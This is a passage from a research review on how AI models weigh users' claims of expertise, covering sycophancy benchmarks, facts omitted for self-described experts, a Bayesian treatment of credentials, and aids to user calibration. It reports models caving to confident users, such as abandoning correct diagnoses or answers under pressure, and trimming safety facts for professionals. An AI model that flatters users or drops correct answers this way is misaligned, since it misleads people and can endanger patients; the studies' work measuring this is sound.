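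The same link appeared inside two small open-weight models. The researchers found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models then gave way to users less often but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities stayed largely intact.

The users in this study never claimed expertise, so its account of how credentials affect models is a prediction. If models treat a credential as evidence, "I'm a nephrologist, and I think the answer is B" should work much like "A nephrologist thinks the answer is B". In both cases the model has only the user's word. One result suggests that this is often enough. When users said a lookup tool had returned an answer, most models followed it nearly as often as when the tool itself returned it.

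Quoting an expert and claiming to be one could still have different effects. Someone who quotes a nephrologist may have misunderstood her, while a nephrologist speaking for herself can answer follow-up questions. But people have an obvious reason to exaggerate their own credentials. Comparing the two directly would need only a small change to Shapira and colleagues' prompts.

### International law and elementary mathematics

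Assistants may be more open to pressure on some subjects than on others. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, cite a finding from *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) that models more often adopt a wrong answer from a self-described expert on international law than on elementary mathematics. Cheng and Reshidi's paper is economic theory and contains no measurements of its own.

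That study had users claim expertise for themselves. It asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects, once plainly and once with a confident wrong claim added. On medical questions, for instance, the user claimed to be an experienced physician. Models adopted the wrong answer 94% of the time in international law and 43% of the time in elementary mathematics.

The 94% figure matches the rate for one old model, GPT-4 (94.2%), and is easily mistaken for an average of all 22 models. Across all subjects, the 22 models' rates average about 38%. GPT-5 adopted the wrong answer 5% of the time in international law and never in elementary mathematics. Both models adopted it more often in international law than in elementary mathematics, but the difference was very small for GPT-5.

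Even the 5% may overstate how often GPT-5 gave way, because Celebi and colleagues counted every answer that matched the user's, including mistakes the model had already made on its own. Across all 13 subjects, GPT-5 matched the user's wrong answer 47 times. In 35 of those cases, it had chosen the same wrong answer before the user said anything. It switched from a correct answer only seven times, compared with 698 times for GPT-4.

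Celebi and colleagues also list abstract algebra and college mathematics among the most vulnerable subjects, so the difference isn't simply between law and mathematics. They suggest that models give way where they are least certain, which fits the entropy results. The international law questions fit this explanation less well, since the paper reports 85% accuracy on them without pressure.

Most importantly, every user in the study who made a false claim also claimed to be an expert in the question's subject, so there is no layperson for comparison. The results show how often models follow a confident self-described expert, but the same models might have followed a confident layperson just as often. Cheng and Reshidi describe the finding accurately, but it does not show that claiming expertise sways models more in law than in mathematics.

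Cheng and Reshidi offer a different explanation for why sycophancy varies by subject. In their model, a company wants its assistant to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones it advertises. If users check all answers equally often, a less reliable assistant does best by exaggerating, because bold answers look well informed. But if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company can benefit from moving answers towards what the user already believes.

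The theory predicts that sycophancy will disappear on topics where the assistant is nearly as reliable as advertised, which could well include elementary mathematics but might not include international law. It also suggests a risk when experts such as cardiologists look up only the answers that surprise them, because a company then has a reason to build an assistant that rarely does. The theory doesn't cover credentials, though, and it still needs a proper test because fitting one contrast between two subjects isn't enough to confirm it.

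### The missing neighbouring field

None of the studies described here compared users from the right field, a neighbouring field and an unrelated one, so we don't know whether an assistant treats a cardiologist as an authority on kidneys.

The physicians in Ping and colleagues' experiment come closest to users with adjacent expertise. They never named a specialty, and the questions covered many different diseases, so most real physicians would have been outside their specialty on many of them. The models may therefore have been deferring partly to experts from neighbouring fields. But they could also have treated each physician as a specialist in the disease at hand, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

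To fill the gap, researchers could keep the question and the false claim the same and change only the occupation the user mentions. They should use questions from both neighbouring fields:

| What the user claims to be | Question about drug doses in kidney disease | Question about heart-rhythm drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Nephrologist | Own field | Neighbouring field |
| Cardiologist | Neighbouring field | Own field |
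| Contract lawyer | Unrelated field | Unrelated field |
| Nothing | No claim | No claim |

If the test used only the kidney questions, cardiologists might appear to have less influence just because models defer less to cardiologists in general. Using both sets of questions accounts for this, since each specialist is tested once in their own field and once in the adjacent one. Including a lawyer tests whether a professional title has an effect even when it is unrelated to the subject. Every user should express the same confidence and give the same reason, to avoid the problem with the layperson who had "read online".

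The result could be expressed as the share of an expert's extra influence that survives the move to a neighbouring field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models give way to 9% of objections from people in their own field, 8% from people in the neighbouring field and 5% from lawyers:

share that survives = (8% − 5%) ÷ (9% − 5%) = 75%

A share near 100% would mean that models treat a cardiologist almost the same as a nephrologist on a question about kidneys, while a share near zero would mean that they treat her like a lawyer, ignoring what she knows about drugs. Neither extreme seems right for someone who knows part of the subject, but the best share depends on how often people like her are correct.

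Some of the objections should be correct, because an assistant that never changes its answer would score perfectly on false claims and still be useless to a nephrologist who has spotted a real mistake. Researchers would need to report separately how often models gave up right answers and how often models corrected wrong ones, as Tang and Lin did.

A fifth user could say only "I'm a doctor", as many people do. If models gave way to this user as often as to the nephrologist on kidney questions and as often as to the cardiologist on heart questions, that would suggest that they treat an unspecified doctor as a specialist in whatever the question is about. If the cardiologist then asked about gabapentin and mentioned only that she was a doctor, models would defer to her as they would to a nephrologist, though she never claimed to be one.

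The experiment would be easy to run. Ping and colleagues posed about 135,000 challenges for each role and would only have had to change the opening words.

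## What do assistants leave out for users they take to be experts?

An assistant can fail an expert by leaving out something the expert needed to know, even if it doesn't give way to a wrong claim. In an experiment on advice about quitting smoking, five of six AI models gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than they gave novices. In two larger studies, though, clinicians got more medical information than patients did. None of the three studies tested experts from a neighbouring field.

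### How a model can represent a user's competence

To leave things out for experts, a model needs some estimate of how much the user knows. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an estimate in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. They recorded the activations for sentences an expert might write, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for sentences a novice might write. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

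expertise vector = average activation for expert sentences − average activation for novice sentences

To score a new message, they measured how far its activation points in the direction of that vector, which mathematicians call a projection:

score = (activation · expertise vector) ÷ length of the expertise vector

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activations average (5, 6) for the expert sentences and (2, 2) for the novice sentences, the expertise vector is the difference, (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A message with the activation (4, 3) scores (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ 5 = 4.8, while one with the activation (1, 2) scores 2.2.

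The researchers gave three models work questions from 20 occupations and added a line stating the user's job, such as "For reference, I am a developer." In nearly every occupation, the score was higher when the user's job matched the question than when the job was in an unrelated field.

Fuentes and Mueller also tested whether the vector affects what a model writes. Adding a multiple of it to the activations made the answers harder to read, with longer sentences and less common words, while subtracting it made them easier to read. The vector also affected a quite different task, deciding whether to hire candidates for an IT job. Adding it raised the smallest model's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%.

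The score also changed with users' race, gender and income, which don't indicate whether a developer can code. The direction varied by model. One model scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while another gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The evidence on race and gender is weak, since a caption in the paper reports no significant differences for either. The reading level of the answers varied with income but mostly not with race or gender.

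These were small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently. The experiment also measured how hard the answers were to read, not whether they left anything out. Its design excluded neighbouring occupations, because it grouped jobs into broad fields such as medicine and technology and took the unrelated jobs from outside the question's field. It is therefore unclear whether answers for a cardiologist who asks about kidneys would score like those for a nephrologist, like those for a lawyer, or somewhere in between.

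If users don't mention their background, a model has to guess it from the question, and it guesses poorly. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, asked GPT-4o to place users at one of five levels of expertise. It was right 16% to 20% of the time from the question alone, no better than chance, which is unsurprising because people at any level might ask the same question. When the model could first ask the user a question or two, its accuracy rose to between 69% and 77% with human participants, who were playing an assigned level of expertise.

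Vocabulary can mislead an assistant about a user's expertise. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes people who used an assistant while taking a test. Novices often copied the exam questions almost word for word, so their messages contained more jargon than the experts' messages and looked more expert. A cardiologist's question about gabapentin would also be full of correct medical language, even if she knew little about kidneys.

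### Fewer facts for expert smokers

Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested whether models give everyone the same advice about quitting smoking. They wrote twelve personas, or short self-descriptions, covering four ages and three levels of expertise. Each persona asked six models four questions, such as "How do I quit smoking?" and "How do I quit smoking with gummies?" The researchers repeated every question five times, both with and without a special instruction to the model:

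6 models × 12 personas × 4 questions × 5 repeats × 2 conditions = 2,880 responses

A program then searched each response for seven kinds of fact: nicotine replacement, prescription drugs, behavioural therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, telephone quit lines and stopping abruptly.

Without the special instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It gave novices an average of 4.17 of the seven facts and experts only 2.74. Its answers to experts were less likely to mention prescription drugs, health risks and quit lines. Four other models gave experts between 0.34 and 0.99 fewer facts on average. Only GPT-5.5 gave experts more facts (4.92) than novices (4.72).

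Answers for experts weren't always shorter. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly more for experts than for novices (1,151 words versus 1,093) but included fewer of the seven facts.

One persona was a 40-year-old lung specialist who knew the research on quitting but had secretly smoked for years. When this persona asked how to quit, one of Claude Sonnet's replies was mostly about the shame that healthcare workers feel about smoking. It contained two of the seven facts, one fewer than a reply to a 16-year-old with no medical knowledge.

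Yousefi and colleagues suggest that models treat a claim of expertise as a sign that the user already knows the basics. But the expert personas often said outright that they did. The retired pharmacist, for instance, claimed to be "very familiar with NRT [nicotine replacement therapy] and cessation drugs". It is ordinary good manners to leave out what someone has just said they know, so these omissions don't show how a model would treat a person who gave only a job title. The expert personas also presented quitting as a personal struggle, which may have invited answers about feelings.

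The personas differed in other ways too. A pulmonologist and a pharmacist have different training, and the smoking histories ranged from a teenager who had recently switched from vaping to a pensioner who had smoked for most of his life. The researchers therefore describe their results as differences between scenarios, not as effects of expertise alone. The personas' expertise also varied in how close it was to the topic. Smoking is part of a pulmonologist's own field, while the youngest "expert" was a 16-year-old who volunteered at a clinic.

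The fact count is also a crude measure. No human reader checked it, and the program might have missed a fact that a model had put in technical language for an expert. The program couldn't tell a recommendation from a warning, either. The pulmonologist may well have known about all the drugs and found the reply about shame more useful than another list. But Yousefi and colleagues point out that a lung doctor may know that a drug exists without ever having considered taking it.

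### A factual floor

The special instruction required models to give every user a fixed set of relevant facts, called a factual floor, whatever expertise the user claimed. They had to name nicotine replacement products and prescription drugs, and cover withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and health risks. They could still adapt their tone, vocabulary and examples to the user. Pregnant users were an exception, because US guidelines don't recommend the drugs or nicotine replacement in pregnancy.

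| Model | Experts' facts minus novices' facts, without the floor | Average facts for all users, without the floor | Average facts for all users, with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.43 | 3.71 | 5.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.99 | 4.10 | 4.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.53 | 5.01 | 5.14 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.52 | 6.14 | 5.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.34 | 4.41 | 5.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.20 | 4.86 | 6.05 |

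The two right-hand columns exclude the question about pregnancy. On the other questions, four models gave clearly more facts with the floor. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, and Grok 4.3 gave fewer.

Most of Grok's loss of facts was harmless. It mentioned abrupt quitting in 4% of answers, down from 56%, because the instruction told models to avoid methods without good evidence. That accounts for about half a fact per answer. But it also mentioned health risks in only 63% of answers, down from 83%, although the instruction required them. Its answers had shrunk to less than half their former length, and they lost some of the required content as a result.

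The floor narrowed the gap between experts and novices in only three of the five models that had a gap. The instruction's wording may explain part of this. It asked for the same core facts whatever the user's apparent expertise, but it specifically banned shortening an answer because someone seemed young or inexpert, with no similar ban for users who seemed expert. Telling models not to skip the basics for professionals might work better, but the researchers didn't test this.

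Giving every user a minimum of explanation would be a nuisance if experts disliked reading what they already knew. In *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of chatbots that advise shoppers, novices felt they had learned more when the chatbot explained each technical feature, while experts seemed little affected. The study recommends showing the explanations to everyone. But a doctor between patients may be less tolerant of familiar material than someone choosing a laptop.

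### When the expert is treating someone else

The experts in the smoking experiment were also the patients. Models seem to behave differently when a professional asks about someone else.

Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, wrote 15,321 questions about recovery from opioid addiction, each in a patient's, a caregiver's and a practitioner's version. The practitioner's version hinted at the role without stating it. Compared with answers to a neutral version of each question, five models' answers to patients scored 15% lower on a measure of how much guidance they contained, and answers to caregivers scored 23% lower. Answers to practitioners were less supportive and harder to read than the neutral ones, but contained about as much guidance.

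On mental health questions, models gave professionals considerably more detail than caregivers or patients. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, described 19 cases to 41 models from the point of view of a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. One case was binge-eating disorder, for which US regulators have approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine. When the user simply asked for a recommendation, the models suggested the drug to 92% of clinicians, 36% of caregivers and 18% of patients. They were also far more likely to specify a dose when the user was a clinician.

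Models often left out advice to consult a professional when they answered clinicians, including it in 66% of those answers, compared with 95% of answers to patients and caregivers. The rate for clinicians ranged from 18% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 95% for Grok 4.3. The exact rates are uncertain because another AI model did the counting, and human readers often disagreed about what counted as such advice. Telling a psychiatrist to see a professional about depression is usually pointless, but a cardiologist with a question about kidneys may need that advice.

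Models also cautioned clinicians and patients differently. For anxiety, they sometimes suggested benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause dependence. Of the 541 answers that mentioned one, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that other drugs should come first. An answer to a clinician might recommend a particular dose for two to four weeks, while an answer to a patient might explain that dependence develops quickly. The answer to the clinician is more precise, but someone who doesn't know the reason for the time limit may be more willing to extend it.

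The clinicians' and patients' messages differed in more than role. The clinicians wrote in the clipped style of medical notes and named the diagnosis, while the patients made spelling mistakes and described how they felt. Models may have given patients fewer drug names partly because the patients' messages didn't name the illness. The clinicians also never stated a specialty, so the models couldn't tell whether psychiatry was the clinicians' own field or a neighbouring one.

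### Correcting a professor and a student

An answer can also contain the fact an expert needs but make it easy to miss. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models respond to requests that include a false statement, using 2,685 such statements across five languages. In one version, a professor of the subject asked for academic papers related to the statement. In another, a student revising for an exam asked for search terms or study resources. A third version asked only whether the statement was true.

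Models objected in some way in 65.3% of their answers to the professor and the student. They did so less often than when asked directly, so in some cases they could recognise the mistake but didn't object to it. Many objections only hinted at the mistake, for example by calling the statement "an oversimplification". In 29.4% of answers, models mixed an objection with praise or agreement, usually putting the agreement first.

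When models did object, they may have been more likely to tell the student than the professor outright that the statement was wrong. The study presents this cautiously. The two users also made different requests: the professor asked for papers on the claim and may have been planning to argue against it, while the student was revising for an exam and needed to know if it was false. The study should have given both users the same request. Every professor also taught the subject in question, so the study tested experts only in their own field.

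The researchers then had 300 people rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading some of the answers. After reading, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 28.7% of the time when the answer merely hinted at the problem, and 46.7% of the time when it plainly said the statement was wrong. German speakers gave similar results, but Chinese speakers didn't follow the pattern. The answers averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any objection.

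Most of these readers were not experts in the subjects. A professor of the subject would probably notice a hint that they missed, because she would know what it referred to. An expert from a neighbouring field might be more like these readers.

Doctors reviewing answers to patients noticed the same problem. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), they looked at ten responses in which GPT-5 had corrected a patient's false assumption. In three, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text, and the rest of the response answered the question as the patient had asked it.

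### The fact a cardiologist lacks

No one has tested what assistants leave out for experts in a neighbouring field, so it is only an inference that an answer shortened for a doctor could omit the one fact about gabapentin that the cardiologist lacks.

Gabapentin builds up when the kidneys fail, which is basic knowledge for a nephrologist. An assistant would probably explain this to a layperson and might skip it for a nephrologist. It might also skip it for a cardiologist, who sounds like a nephrologist but knows as little about this as a layperson.

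Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full answer contains seven facts, and the assistant drops three of them for any doctor. The nephrologist knows all seven and loses nothing. The cardiologist knows six. If the assistant picked the three at random, the chance of dropping the one she lacks would be

3 ÷ 7 = about 43%

How drugs leave the body is a basic topic in medicine, so an assistant that leaves out whatever seems most basic could be more likely to omit it than one that omits topics at random.

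An assistant told to keep the important facts may still leave out something the user needs. *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train medical models to adapt to the user. One of its sample corrections is to shorten an explanation to suit the user "while keeping essential information." But which information is essential depends on what the user doesn't know, and the assistant can't tell that from "I'm a doctor."

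There are good reasons to doubt the inference. The cardiologist is asking about a patient, so she is more like the clinicians in the mental health study than like the pulmonologist who wanted to quit smoking. Those clinicians got more detail than patients did, and nearly every mention of a benzodiazepine came with some caution. A model may still warn about a dangerous dose even when it trims general advice. If she mentions that the patient has advanced kidney disease, a competent model also has an obvious reason to bring up the dose.

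The risk is greater if she doesn't mention the kidneys because she doesn't realise they matter. The assistant would have to raise the subject, and it might not if it assumes a doctor has already checked. It could also give her a suitably low dose without explaining why. Her patient would be safe, but she wouldn't know to check kidney function before prescribing the drug to another patient.

An experiment could test both versions of her question, with and without the kidney disease. Each version would come from a cardiologist, a nephrologist and a user who claims no expertise, with nothing else changed. Human readers would record whether each answer explains that the dose depends on the kidneys, and how prominently. If answers to the cardiologist omit this explanation more often than answers to the user who claims no expertise, then her credential led the assistant to leave out a fact she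 needed.

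## How much should a claim of expertise change an answer?

A user's claim to be an expert should change an assistant's answer only as far as it makes the user more likely to be right. The size of the change depends on how often people with the user's background get such questions right and on how sure the assistant already is. With the numbers assumed below, an expert in the question's field can overturn an answer the assistant was 90% sure of, while an expert from a neighbouring field can only make the assistant less sure.

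### What the claim is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The assistant gives one a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance, and the user favours the second. Call the user's accuracy a, and assume that it is the same whichever answer is true. Assume too that the user's mistakes are independent of the assistant's. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the odds that the user is right:

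new odds = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (a ÷ (1 − a))

The first part is the odds before the user gave an opinion. The second is how many times likelier the user is to favour an answer when it is right than when it is wrong. If a nephrologist gets 95% of kidney-dosing questions right, the new odds are

(0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.11

Odds of 2.11 to 1 are a chance of 2.11 ÷ 3.11, or about 68%. The same calculation for other users gives:

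| Who favours the second answer | Assumed accuracy | Chance that the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who is guessing | 50% | 10% |
| An expert from a neighbouring field | 70% | 21% |
| A self-described expert in the field, if one in five is no expert and guesses | 86% | 41% |
| A genuine expert in the field | 95% | 68% |

All the accuracies are assumptions, since nobody seems to have measured how often cardiologists are right about kidney dosing.

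False claims of expertise hurt honest experts too. Suppose real nephrologists are right 95% of the time, but one in five people who claim to be nephrologists is guessing and is right only half the time. The group's accuracy then falls to (80% × 95%) + (20% × 50%) = 86%. The assistant can't tell which of them are genuine, so it should keep its original answer even when a real nephrologist objects.

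The user's answer becomes more likely than the assistant's only when the user's accuracy is higher than the assistant's confidence in its own answer, which is 90% here. An assistant that was only 60% sure should therefore be much easier to persuade. In that case, the cardiologist's opinion would raise the chance that her answer is correct from 40% to 61%.

Being probably right isn't always enough to justify acting. Suppose a full dose does ten units of harm to a patient who needed a lower one, and a low dose does one unit of harm to a patient who could have taken the full one. Even if the nephrologist has a 68% chance of being right that the full dose is safe, the expected harms are

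full dose: 32% × 10 = 3.2

lower dose: 68% × 1 = 0.68

The assistant should then admit that the nephrologist is probably right and still recommend starting low or checking first.

### When the simple calculation misleads

Experts from neighbouring fields may be more accurate when one answer is true than when another is. Suppose that when the usual dose of a drug is safe for kidney patients, a cardiologist says so 95% of the time, but when it isn't, she still calls it safe 60% of the time out of habit. She is then only about 1.6 times (95 ÷ 60) more likely to call the dose safe when it is than when it isn't, so her saying so raises a 10% chance that it is safe to 15%. If she instead argued for a lower dose, against her habit, her opinion would be stronger evidence. She is 8 times (40 ÷ 5) more likely to do that when the usual dose is unsafe than when it is safe, so her opinion would raise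 a 10% chance that it is unsafe to 47%.

Her opinion is worth nothing if it came from the same assistant. Suppose she asked the assistant about gabapentin yesterday, and it recommended the usual dose, as it does one time in ten. Today she repeats that recommendation as her own view. She had the same one-in-ten chance of hearing it whether or not it is correct, so

new odds = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.1 ÷ 0.1) = 0.11

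The chance stays at 10% no matter how distinguished she is. If she had checked the recommendation against what she knows before repeating it, her opinion would carry some weight, but only as much as the quality of the check justifies.

Users can make the same mistake in the other direction. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who tells a chatbot what they suspect and gets back examples chosen to fit that suspicion. A user who treats those examples as independent evidence becomes more confident without learning anything about the world, even if they reason perfectly and don't want to be flattered. An assistant can guard against both mistakes by asking expert users where their views come from.

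### How models weigh a doctor's opinion

*BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to measure sycophancy, treating the user's stated belief as evidence. One of its two measures is whether adding that belief moves a model further from the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. A model that becomes somewhat less sure when a nephrologist disagrees is not sycophantic on this measure. Shapira and colleagues likewise judge a change of answer by the evidence the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer turned out to be correct. They also found that models followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past, which is at least a change in the right direction.

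In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors' opinions affect models, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model listed possible diagnoses alone, and then again after seeing a simulated clinician's list. When a simulated expert's list included the right diagnosis, the share of model lists that included it rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of that gain was probably copying. When the clinician had missed the right diagnosis, the share fell by 5.4 points.

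The researchers then had the clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o gave up 100% of its wrong diagnoses when the clinician argued for the right one, but also gave up 97% of its right diagnoses when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering gave up only about 27% of their wrong diagnoses and 6% to 7% of their right ones.

Which behaviour is better depends on who is arguing. Take 100 disagreements in which either the model or the user is right, and use 7% as the rate at which GPT-5 gives up right answers. The chances calculated above imply that a neighbouring-field expert would be right in 21 of them and a home-field expert in 68:

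| Who disagrees with the model | Right answers if it behaves like GPT-4o | Right answers if it behaves like GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert from a neighbouring field | 23 | 79 |
| Expert in the question's own field | 69 | 48 |

A model that always gives way suits the nephrologist but not the cardiologist, who is better served by one that keeps to its answer. A better model would tell good arguments from bad ones. Most can do this to some extent, since 20 of the 21 versions gave way more often to plausible wrong diagnoses than to implausible ones. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 74% of its correct diagnoses when the clinician asserted a wrong one without giving reasons, compared with 43% when the clinician gave reasons. The researchers suggest that it may have treated the unexplained assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgment.

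Users can reduce their own influence on a model's answer by admitting doubt. When GPT-5 answered without extended reasoning, a clinician's misleading list of diagnoses lowered the share of the model's lists that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning eliminated this drop without reducing the benefit of an expert's list. Tang and Lin had not tested this kind of user disclaimer. The disclaimer was less effective at stopping GPT-5 from repeating the clinician's most dangerous suggestions.

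### Four adjustments that people confuse

People who say an assistant should treat an expert as an expert may mean any of four changes to its answer. An assistant that makes all four as soon as it reads "I'm a doctor" will get some of them wrong.

| What the assistant adjusts | What the adjustment should depend on | For the cardiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What the user can follow | Use medical terms without defining them |
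| Which facts to include | The chance that the user lacks a fact, and the harm if they do | Explain that the kidneys clear gabapentin |
| How readily to accept the user's view | The user's accuracy on this question, the assistant's own certainty, and any evidence the user offers | Keep recommending a lower dose unless she gives a good reason not to |
| Whether to give hazardous help | How much damage a false claimant could do, and whether anyone has verified the claim | Does not arise, because dosing information is public |

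A job title is good evidence of which technical terms someone knows, and a wrong guess does little harm. A cardiologist knows what "creatinine clearance" means, and someone who doesn't can ask.

A claim of expertise is weaker evidence about which facts a user knows, and a wrong guess may go unnoticed because people can't ask about a fact they don't know is missing. Suppose 100 doctors each spend five seconds reading that the kidneys clear gabapentin, which takes about eight minutes in total. If even one of them didn't know it and would have overdosed a patient, the sentence was worth including. The same reasoning supports including a minimum set of facts whatever expertise the user claims, but only facts whose absence could do harm, since a long list of reminders would bury the important one.

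The probability calculation determines how readily the assistant should accept the user's view. The calculation should use the accuracy the user has demonstrated, and a job title is only a rough guide to that. The conversation may contain better evidence. If the cardiologist says that a blood test showed a safe level of the drug, the assistant can weigh the test result and largely ignore her title. However, models sometimes drop even a verified answer when a doctor objects.

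Hazardous help means information or work that could seriously hurt other people, such as help with making a dangerous pathogen. Here the important question is who is asking, and a claim that is nearly always true may not be good enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 990 of 1,000 people who claim to be virologists are honest and each gains one unit of benefit from the help. The other ten each do 1,000 units of harm:

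benefit = 990 × 1 = 990

harm = 10 × 1,000 = 10,000

The claim of expertise is true 99% of the time. That would be enough for a question about vocabulary, but here, helping everyone who makes the claim does about ten times more harm than good. Sounding knowledgeable doesn't settle the matter, because a skilled person can also have bad intentions. For help this dangerous, the assistant needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as an account that a laboratory has verified and is responsible for.

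### Explanations that reveal a disagreement

Even if the assistant adjusts correctly, the cardiologist still has to decide whether to trust it or herself. General warnings may help a little, just as warning people about invented terms helped a little with overclaiming. Researchers have also tested more specific aids to calibration.

The best evidence on experts comes from *Knowing (Not) to Know*, which tested whether seeing how an AI reasons makes people judge their own ability more accurately. In the first of two experiments, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price. The agents could let an AI predict the price of any flat instead, without seeing its prediction. Half of them first saw charts of how features such as size and year of construction affected the AI's prices.

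Agents who saw no charts expected to get 54.2% of their predictions right but got 10.8% right, a gap of about 43 percentage points. Those who saw the charts expected 43.7% and got 14.4%, a gap of about 29 points. Most of this reduction came from lower confidence, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Agents who saw the charts also handed 54% of the flats to the AI, compared with 41% for those who didn't, and the average error across all flats fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. The AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000.

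The second experiment recruited 200 people who worked in finance or insurance, and analysed 152 of them after excluding inattentive participants. They predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Explanations cut their overestimation from 11.8 to 4.2 points. Confidence fell among people who said the AI's reasoning was unlike their own but hardly changed among those who found it similar, although that comparison wasn't randomised.

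Explanations lowered people's confidence even when it was already too low. On loans that people usually misjudged, confidence fell from 67.5% to 61.0%, which was still too high for an accuracy of about 46%. On loans that people usually judged correctly, it fell from 69.8% to 66.2%, further below their accuracy of about 80%.

Both experiments tested people in their own field. The method might work well in a neighbouring field, where an expert's reasoning is more likely to differ from a good AI's. It could fail if the two fields look so alike that the expert doesn't notice where they differ, so the assistant would do better to point out the difference. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that do this by comparing the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give. These explanations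 improved people's own decision-making more than ordinary explanations did, without making them less accurate while using the AI. The study measured skill, not calibration, but a cardiologist might benefit from both.

Ordinary explanations often just make an answer more convincing. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

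Citations may similarly make people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they took its advice 77% of the time if they judged that a cited source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when they judged that a source supported it, compared with 92% otherwise. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so answers with supporting citations may have been more persuasive for other reasons.

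People with partial knowledge may be especially at risk of trusting a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) grouped people by how well they said they could solve a problem. Those who were unsure were the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short summary of the model's reasoning. For people who had no idea how to solve it, every kind of explanation helped, and giving reasons both for and against an answer reduced the risk of false trust. An expert in a neighbouring field may be more like the unsure group, but the study grouped people by their own ratings, not by profession.

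An explanation is most useful when it makes an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For gabapentin, an explanation that points the cardiologist to a dosing table is better than three paragraphs of pharmacology. The best kind of help also depends on the task. In the three experiments of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations written by a language model were the most helpful aid for law-school logic questions, but a different kind of help worked better for abstract visual puzzles.

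### Confidence signals that people can learn to read

An assistant can also state how sure it is, but users have to learn what its percentages mean. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 members of the public a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgment of which colour was most common and its confidence in that judgment. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

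For some participants, the AI was overconfident. They judged it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten of 50. Li and Steyvers modelled what they had learned with this formula:

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. When the AI reports 50% confidence, the last term is zero, so only b matters. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. At first, people acted as if a report of 50% meant a 65% chance that the AI was right, and by the end they acted as if it meant a 13% chance.

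People learned almost as well when the AI was underconfident or well calibrated. But when its signal was reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong, 44% failed to learn the pattern. A cardiologist would find learning much harder than these participants did, because she won't find out within seconds whether each dose was right.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested whether seeing an AI's probabilities helps people judge how confident to be in their own answers. In the experiment, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each cell was cancerous. They saw the right answer after each of the first 100 images and the AI's prediction after each of the next 100, then took a test without help. The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy.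 Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only "blast" (an immature cell that can indicate cancer) or "non-blast".

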